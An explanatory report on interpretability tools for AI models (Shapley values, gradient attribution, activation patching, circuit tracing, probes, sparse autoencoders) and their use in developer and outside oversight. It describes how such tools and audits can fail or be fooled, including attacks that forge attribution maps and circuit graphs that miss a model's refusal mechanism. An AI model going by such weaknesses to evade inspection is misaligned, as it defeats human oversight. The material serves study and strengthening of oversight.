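# Explanation tools for AI models and their use in internal and external oversight

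## What explanation tools are and who uses them for oversight

Explanation tools are methods and software that show why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produced an output, or what the model represents internally. Some mark the words in a prompt that most affected an answer. Others measure the numbers inside the model and search them for patterns that match recognisable concepts, such as a language, a place or an error in code. AI developers use these tools for internal oversight, which is the checking of models by a developer's own staff and systems. Some developers now also give outside assessors partial access to these tools.

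People want explanation tools because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. A developer can therefore have every number in a model and still not know why it recommended one loan and advised against another. Explanation tools might help others hold developers to account, or they might only help developers understand their own products better.

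### How a language model turns text into output

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm changes the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output, differ from prompt to prompt.

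Most leading models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts. Software splits a prompt, such as "The ferry to Dover leaves at", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Modern transformers have dozens or even hundreds of layers, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96.

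Each layer contains attention heads and a feedforward network. For each token, such as "at", an attention head computes a weighting over that token and all the earlier ones, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weighting. One head might put most of its weighting on "ferry" and another on "leaves". The feedforward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of individual neurons.

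The layer adds both results to the list it received. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads added and $f_\ell$ is what the feedforward network added. After the last layer the model rescales the list and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "noon", attaches it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

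Because the final list is a sum, an investigator can split the score for "noon" into a share for each component (a part that can be examined separately, such as a head or a layer). Each share is called an attribution. The split is exact only if the investigator treats the last rescaling as a constant, and it captures only direct effects. A head with a small direct share can still matter a great deal because of what later layers do with its output.

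Explanation tools can use gradients of an output score to estimate how sensitive the output is to each input token. A gradient is the rate at which one number in the computation changes when another changes slightly. If the gradient of the score for "noon" with respect to some number in the embedding of "ferry" is 3, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Training algorithms also use gradients, but of the model's error, to adjust the weights. The sensitivity estimate holds for small changes but can be wrong for large ones.

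### Explaining an output, understanding a model, disclosing documents

Suppose a bank uses a language model to help screen loan applications and turns down an applicant. She may want to know which parts of her application most influenced the model's recommendation. A journalist might ask whether the model infers any applicant's nationality from their surname and uses it in its recommendations. A lawyer might ask what data the developer trained the model on and who tested it before the sale.

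These requests call for different evidence. The applicant wants an explanation of one output. The journalist's question belongs to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings and not only its outputs. The answer might be a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the model's activations, that corresponds to nationality and appears across thousands of applications. The lawyer is asking for transparency, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which means making those processes understandable to people. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction matters because a developer can share extensive documentation about a model that nobody inside or outside the company understands.

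*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that documentation records what a developer intended, and that a deployed system may since have drifted from it through further training or changed prompts. Explanations can also be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they don't match the computation that produced the output. For example, "the applicant's income was too low" may satisfy everyone who reads it and have nothing to do with what happened inside the model.

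### Kinds of access

The access a developer grants limits what an investigator can find. Later writers have largely kept the definitions of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access lets an investigator only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, which sometimes include the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). White-box access lets an investigator inspect or alter the weights, activations or gradients, and train the model further to see what changes. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and internal test findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would extend it to governance records and staff interviews.

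White-box access to a model does not include access to the developer's documents. Someone with a full copy of the weights can compute any gradient but may still not know what data went into training, who raised concerns about the model, or which test results the company set aside. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose developers publish the weights and whatever else is needed to run the model. Anyone with suitable hardware then has white-box access, but the training data and the company's internal discussions can stay private.

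Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and the literature uses the term in two senses. Casper and colleagues use it to mean partial access to a model's internals, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the material around the model (logs, system prompts, and records of the tools an AI agent used) but not to the weights. A bank that rents a model from a developer may have excellent grey-box access in the second sense but no access to the internals.

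*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that black-box evidence, which comes from querying a system, is faithful to how the system would behave in practice, whereas a claim about internals needs a further argument that the internal pattern affects behaviour. A disadvantage of black-box evidence is that an investigator can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Casper and colleagues base much of their argument for deeper access on this limit.

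### Who uses the tools, and for what decisions

A developer's own teams have the fullest view of its models. They need to decide whether to release a model or use it inside the company, and which faults to fix first. But they also work for a firm that wants to release its models, and good explanation tools do nothing to relieve the pressure this creates. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams being pushed to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

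Outside assessors have a narrower job, which Brundage and colleagues divide into verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring the properties of a model or of the company that runs it). If a developer announces that its interpretability work found no sign of deception, the assessor must decide whether the claim holds and how confident to be in it. Accounts differ on how much access assessors typically get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as usual for trusted third parties, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box access.

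A regulator has to decide whether a company broke a rule and what to do about it. Vadlamani and colleagues assign regulators grey-box or white-box access, but the forensic study treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator. The difference probably comes from timing, since the forensic study concerns a regulator that arrives after an incident and depends on the developer's cooperation for deeper access. A legal power to demand records is of limited use to an agency without staff who can interpret activations.

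Deployers, the organisations that use another company's model in their own products or decisions, must decide whether to buy it, which tasks to give it, and where a person should check the result. They seldom buy a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with filters, web access and an interface. An explanation of the model may do little to explain a failure that began in a filter. Deployers also have to deal with the people their decisions affect. Casper and colleagues note that in the European Union, someone harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation of it.

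### Accountability in four steps

Accountability requires more than this. Much of the AI literature borrows its definition from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a manager. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds the lawyers and advocacy groups who act for people harmed.

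Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) states flatly that there is no accountability without sanction. Bovens defines the requirements more broadly. The obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The consequence can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum that uncovered the problem. National audit offices, for example, usually cannot punish anyone but report to parliaments that can. An outside assessor of AI models can occupy a similar position, provided that someone with the power to impose consequences reads the report.

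Bovens wrote about public officials, who generally know what they did. An AI developer may not know what its model does, so for explanation tools the sequence has to begin earlier, with discovery. Four steps then follow one another:

1. Someone detects a problem. A tool contributes here if it finds a real fault that cheaper checks would have missed, or finds it sooner.
2. Someone independent can verify it, by repeating the measurement or by reaching the same conclusion another way.
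3. The finding reaches those entitled to know, in a form they can use. Depending on the case that may mean a board, a regulator, a deployer or the people affected.
4. A consequence follows. The developer repairs the model, delays a release, loses a contract or pays a fine.

Research has not covered these steps evenly. Chaturvedi and colleagues sorted 122 studies by the aspects of accountability each one addressed, and found that the studies addressed disclosure and oversight most often and enforcement and redress least often.

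Some steps in oversight do not need an explanation tool. ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. It reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were rated high-risk more often than white defendants who did not. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the program's developer replied that its scores were fair by another standard, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about which measure of fairness should count, and examining the program's internals could not have settled that.

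In the bank example, suppose an engineer at the model's developer trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The probe detects nationality, which the model has inferred from surnames. When she removes the probe's nationality direction from the activations, 60 of 1,000 test recommendations change. She then swaps the surnames in the same applications and the recommendations shift in the same way, so her tool is accurate and has found a real fault.

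She writes it up for her product manager. An outside assessor is testing the same model that week, but he has black-box access and his brief covers only cyberattacks, so he never looks at loans. His contract also forbids him to publish without the developer's consent. The bank receives a document that gives the model's average accuracy, and the applicant receives a letter about her income. Nobody with the authority to stop the sale hears of the probe, and the model ships on schedule.

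A better probe would have changed none of this. The assessor could have confirmed the fault with the surname test alone, without access to the model's activations, if anyone had told him to run it. The bank would have learned the result only if someone had a duty to disclose it, and someone with the power to hold back the sale would have needed a reason to do so.

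## Tools that trace an output to inputs and components

The applicant the bank turned down wanted to know which parts of her application most influenced the model's recommendation. Attribution methods score each part. Some need only the model's outputs, and others need its gradients. Tracing an output to attention heads and layers usually requires permission to change activations while the model runs. Every attribution compares the output with what it would have been under some alternative, and whoever runs the software has to choose that alternative. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from this choice.

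### Shapley values

Suppose the bank also has a conventional predictive model that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from two inputs, income (A) and years in the current job (B). For one applicant, the estimate is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Together, the two inputs raise the estimate by 0.7. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, because the inputs reinforce each other.

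The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here A gets (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45 and B gets (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, which sum to 0.70. For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

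where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs it is always one half.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions and is now a standard method for predictive models. The paper proves that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one contribution per input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. A SHAP explanation starts from a base value, usually the model's average prediction, and lists how much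 each input raises or lowers it to reach the prediction being explained.

Computing time grows quickly with the number of inputs because the formula runs over every subset of them. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast in general as the number of inputs grows. People therefore use approximations. Kernel SHAP queries the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, so it needs only black-box access and some background data. Tree SHAP is a faster version for models built from decision trees, and it needs access to the trees themselves.

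Defining what it means for an input to be absent is a harder problem. A credit model can't run without an income figure, so the software has to substitute one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common choices: a single fixed reference value, values drawn from a reference population regardless of the applicant's other inputs, or values typical of people who share those inputs.

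The choice of reference can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. For example, a linear model might add 0.01 to its estimate for every £1,000 of income. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference. For an applicant who earns £30,000, income contributes −0.10 if the reference is an average income of £40,000, and +0.30 if the reference is zero. Both calculations are correct, even though her income counts against her in the first and in her favour in the second.

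The treatment of correlated inputs matters just as much. Suppose the model ignores nationality but relies on postcode, and the two are correlated in the data. If the software fills gaps without regard to the other inputs, nationality scores exactly zero, which accurately reflects the model's calculation. But this method may also run the model on implausible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. If the software instead fills gaps with values typical of similar people, nationality gets a non-zero score because knowing it helps to predict the postcode and so the output. A lender accused of discrimination would prefer the zero, while its critics would prefer the non-zero score. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods generally agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which is rare in data about people.

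A proposed ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions is meant to show readers which assumptions produced the numbers. An outside assessor who receives a SHAP chart without the baseline can't repeat or dispute the calculation.

### Gradient attribution

A gradient, or slope, measures what a small nudge to an input would do, whereas the Shapley value measures what having the input at all did. To compare them, let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) in the repayment model, and suppose the model computes

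$$f(a,b) = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab$$

This gives the same four outputs as before. At $a = b = 1$, the slope is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. These sum to 1.0, more than the 0.70 to be explained, because each slope includes the full 0.3 from the joint term $0.3ab$.

Gradients are attractive because they take little computation. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the slopes) are enough to score every input, however long the prompt is. The investigator needs white-box access, or at least a developer willing to return gradients. For text, the software computes a slope for every number in each token's embedding and combines them into one score per token, which it can display by shading the words.

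Slopes mislead when a response has levelled off. Suppose a model's output rises with income up to some threshold and then stays flat. An applicant well above the threshold gets a gradient of zero for income, although without her income the model would have turned her down. Integrated Gradients is a method that deals with this by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the actual input $x$:

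$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The software must calculate the gradient at many points along the path, but the scores then sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. For the repayment model, the scores are 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values.

That match depends on the shape of the function. Replacing $ab$ with $ab^2$ leaves the four outputs unchanged, so the Shapley values stay at 0.45 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients now gives 0.40 and 0.30, because its path passes through intermediate values where the two functions differ. The plain gradient gives 0.6 and 0.7, which ranks B above A. Integrated Gradients also has the baseline problem, which is worse for language models because a common baseline, an embedding of all zeros, doesn't correspond to any word.

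### Methods that disagree or ignore the model

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation in this work below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two methods rank the inputs identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Of the practitioners interviewed for the 2022 study, 84% had run into such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to settle them.

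*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the comparison on data from COMPAS, the reoffending program that ProPublica investigated, and found the same disagreement. It argues that most of the disagreement comes from how the methods measure an effect and which baseline they use, and that the explanations differ less in quality than they seem to. The repayment example supports this view, since all three sets of numbers are correct. This doesn't help the applicant much, because the reason in her letter can still depend on which software the bank installed. She also can't expect a better method to remove the problem entirely, since there are proofs that no attribution method meets every reasonable requirement at once.

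A more serious failure is an explanation that has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They studied image classifiers, for which attribution methods produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the important pixels. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change.

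When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. They also trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

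*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the data and the task. On tasks designed to control for this, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. So the 2018 results are weak grounds for ranking methods. The later paper still accepts that an explanation used for debugging has to depend on the model. Rerunning a tool on a randomised copy of the model remains an easy way to check this.

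Sarpong and Commey also describe well-documented attacks that produce almost any attribution map an attacker wants while barely changing the prediction. This matters for oversight because the company under review often computes the map itself.

### Ablation and activation patching

Input attribution can show that a surname affected a recommendation, but not which parts of the model carried the effect. To find those parts, researchers intervene on individual components. In the simplest intervention, ablation, they overwrite one component's activations with zero or with their average over many prompts as the model runs, then measure how much the output changes.

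Activation patching uses a second prompt to make the comparison more specific. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". The right continuation is "Anna". To find out which components produce it, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Run this clean prompt and save all the activations. The measure is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". Suppose it is 3.
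2. Write a corrupted prompt that swaps the two names and leaves every other word alone, so that "Tom" becomes the right answer. Suppose the measure falls to −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activations of one attention head with those saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation proceed normally.
4. Measure the output again. Suppose it is now 1.

The share of the effect recovered is

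$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.5$$

This head's activations are enough to restore half of the difference between the prompts. The shares restored by different components need not sum to 1, so this doesn't mean the head is responsible for half of the difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

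Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the component is necessary for the model's output. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection, for example from one head to one later head, without changing the first head's output to other components. All these methods produce a map of scores over layers, heads or connections. The map shows where a computation happens, but the investigator needs further experiments to work out what the computation is.

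The investigator needs white-box access that includes permission to change activations during a run. A finer-grained search takes more computation, because each component or connection needs a separate run. Software can automate the search by removing connections one at a time and restoring those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. The connections that remain are called a circuit. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once.

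Interventions have a baseline problem too. Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, an average or its value on a corrupted prompt, and each choice makes a different comparison. Setting a head to zero may put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, and in that case part of the damage comes from the unusual state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that scores for circuits change a great deal with seemingly minor details of how researchers carry out the ablation.

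Ablation can also miss components that matter, because models often have several routes to the same output. Suppose two heads can each carry the name "Anna" to the end of the sentence. Ablating either one lowers the measure only from 3 to 2.9, since the other serves as a backup. Ablating both lowers it to 0. An investigator who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value would give each head 1.5, but computing it requires testing combinations of heads, and a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs alone. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason strict tests of necessity are hard to pass. If removing a component changes nothing, an overseer therefore has only weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

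### Relevance patching

Patching every component of a large model separately takes too long, so researchers estimate the results. Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation that a patch would make by the gradient of the output measure:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \bigl(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\bigr) \cdot g_n$$

Here $n_{\text{original}}$ and $n_{\text{patch}}$ are a component's activations on the two prompts, and $g_n$ is the gradient at the original activation. If a neuron's activation would go from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once. However, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and a patch is often a large one. Gradients with respect to inputs have the same weakness. In a deep network, the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

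Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula and the number of passes but replaces $g_n$ with a coefficient from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the output measure and works backwards, dividing the amount at each layer among the components below according to their contributions. The rules for each type of layer are meant to keep the total constant, largely by treating some parts of the computation as constants, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales each list of numbers.

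Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about giving, in eight models with up to 7 billion weights. For the feedforward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This was the largest gain, and gains were strongest for the feedforward outputs and the running list of numbers that passes between layers. The results come from one simple type of sentence, so they don't show that relevance patching would track an unfamiliar behaviour in a much larger model equally well.

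A high correlation also shows only that the estimate reproduces the results of activation patching, including any effects that patching misses. If a backup head compensates for a patched component, patching can miss that component's effect, and an estimate that matches patching perfectly will miss it too. An estimate that treats attention weightings as constants also assigns no effect to a component that influences the output only by changing which positions a later head attends to.

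### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect list of important heads and neurons would be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic, starts by replacing the model's feedforward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to interpret, and leaves the attention heads unchanged. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to identify what a model represents.

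The transcoder is made up of features, each of which reads the model's activations at one layer and can add to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the original feedforward outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

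To explain one output, the researchers then build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the candidate outputs. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. They hold the attention weightings at their values from the real run, so that the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to the input it receives.

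One example prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word feed features that promote its first letter, and these lead to features that promote the output "DAG".

A raw graph can have millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes with little influence, which cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. Two teams could reasonably draw different diagrams from the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues admit they made many labelling mistakes even for addition, where they could check every case. For example, they mistook a feature that detects numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that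 represents sums ending in 5.

Circuit tracing requires the model's weights, every layer's activations on a large body of text, and a lot of computing before it can produce the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. After that training, each graph takes much less computing.

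These tools typically err because the substitute differs from the real model. In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the test was demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. To correct the mismatch on a particular prompt, researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the corrected substitute matches the original exactly only because the error nodes absorb every failure. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. The same work describes circuits built from readable features. Their interpreted parts reached a faithfulness score of just 0.21, and the circuits depended heavily on the uninterpreted remainder.

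Better evidence comes from changing a feature in the real model and checking whether the effects match the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. The graph's predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. In their case studies, they usually changed groups of features together and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. A graph is best treated as a set of hypotheses to test on the real model.

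Some graphs leave out the very step that an overseer would want to see:

- Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, the model answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but gave no account of how the model picked out 1945. That step ran through attention, which the method holds fixed.
- Asked in scrambled spelling to write password-stealing software, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
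- A model may answer a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. Graphs show only active features by default, so the suppressed ones don't appear.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the attention gap with a method that explains attention weightings through pairs of interacting features and adds these explanations to the graph. Graphs may not help an investigator more than simpler tools do. In one test with planted decision rules, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues found in *Pando* (2026) that gradients and relevance patching helped, while circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

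### Software

Lundberg and Lee published the code for SHAP, a method for explaining conventional predictive models, as the *shap* library. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey covers SHAP alongside LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. Both methods can work with only query access to the model.

The main open tool for circuit tracing in language models is *circuit-tracer*, a Python library. According to its maintainers, users can compute an attribution graph, view and annotate it in a browser, and set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. The library requires a model that already has trained transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, intended to work at larger scale. Barez and colleagues also mention Neuronpedia, a website with interactive graphs, and have released notebooks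 that reproduce key findings with many of the methods they survey. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues have published their code for relevance patching.

All of these language-model tools require access to a model's internals, so in practice outsiders use them on open-weight models. Assessors who can only query a closed commercial model can still delete words from a prompt and estimate Shapley values from the changes in its answers. They depend on the developer for patching or circuit tracing. The developer either gives them deeper access or runs the analysis itself, in which case it also chooses the prompts and the baseline.

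## Tools that read out what a model represents

Attribution can show that a surname changed a loan recommendation and that one attention head carried the effect. It doesn't show what information the head passed on, which could have been the applicant's nationality, her sex or just the spelling of her name. Other tools try to read that information from the activations. The simplest are small classifiers that detect one property, and the most elaborate are language models that write several paragraphs about a single activation. All of them can report something that didn't affect the model's answer, so investigators also need to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

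### Linear probes

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the nationality probe from the bank example has weights (0.9, 1.2) and a constant of −1. The total is 1.8 + 1.2 − 1 = 2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the applicant is foreign. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

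Training a probe requires labelled examples. The engineer might take 1,000 applications from people whose nationality she knows, run each one through the model, and save the activation at one layer for the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Software then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$-\bigl[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is 1 for foreign applicants and 0 for everyone else. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. She keeps some applications back to test the probe on examples it hasn't seen.

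This procedure does not depend on what the model does with the activation. For example, the model may keep the spelling of a surname in its activations only because it will have to repeat the name in a letter. With enough examples, the probe can learn which spellings go with which nationality, and it will then be accurate even if the model never infers nationality. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call probes correlational for this reason.

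Probes can also learn shortcuts. If most of the foreign applicants in the training data asked for small loans, the probe may be detecting loan size instead of nationality. Testing it on applications where nationality and loan size are unrelated would expose this. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form that no single weighted sum can read.

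### Steering as a test of a readout

A readout is more convincing if changing what it measures also changes the output. Steering does this by adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs. To remove the nationality direction, the engineer scales the probe's weights to length 1, which gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). She then subtracts however much of $d$ the activation contains:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

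For the activation (2, 1), the amount is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting that much of $d$ gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of $d$ because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The probe's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27. The model then finishes its computation from the changed activation, and the engineer compares the two recommendations.

If the recommendation changes, later parts of the model were probably using information that lies along $d$. That information might not be nationality, since the same direction may also carry the spelling of the surname. If the recommendation stays the same, the model may not have used the direction, or it may have had another copy of the information at a different token or layer.

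Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt a model, so a careful test also removes or adds a random direction of the same size for comparison. Adding a direction is usually weaker evidence than removing one, because adding a large amount of it can produce behaviour that the direction had no part in on the original prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to name the property in advance, but sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has named. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. If this is right, individual neurons will be hard to interpret, but each activation will still be a sum of a few meaningful directions.

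A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, one per feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

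The function $f$ sets most coefficients to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large coefficients count against the autoencoder. Some newer versions instead fix the number of features that may be active.

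Suppose an autoencoder for two-number activations has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activation (2, 1) exactly as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with an error of 0 and coefficients that sum to 3. It could also approximate the activation as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1 and a single coefficient of 2. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the exact description has the lower loss, 1.5 against 2. When $\lambda$ is 2, the approximation has the lower loss, 5 against 6, and the autoencoder discards part of the activation.

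Real autoencoders are much bigger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of values in each activation. Training on 500 million tokens of text took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

The features come without names. As in circuit tracing, researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to do so. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" is therefore a guess, and it may not describe what the feature does when it activates weakly.

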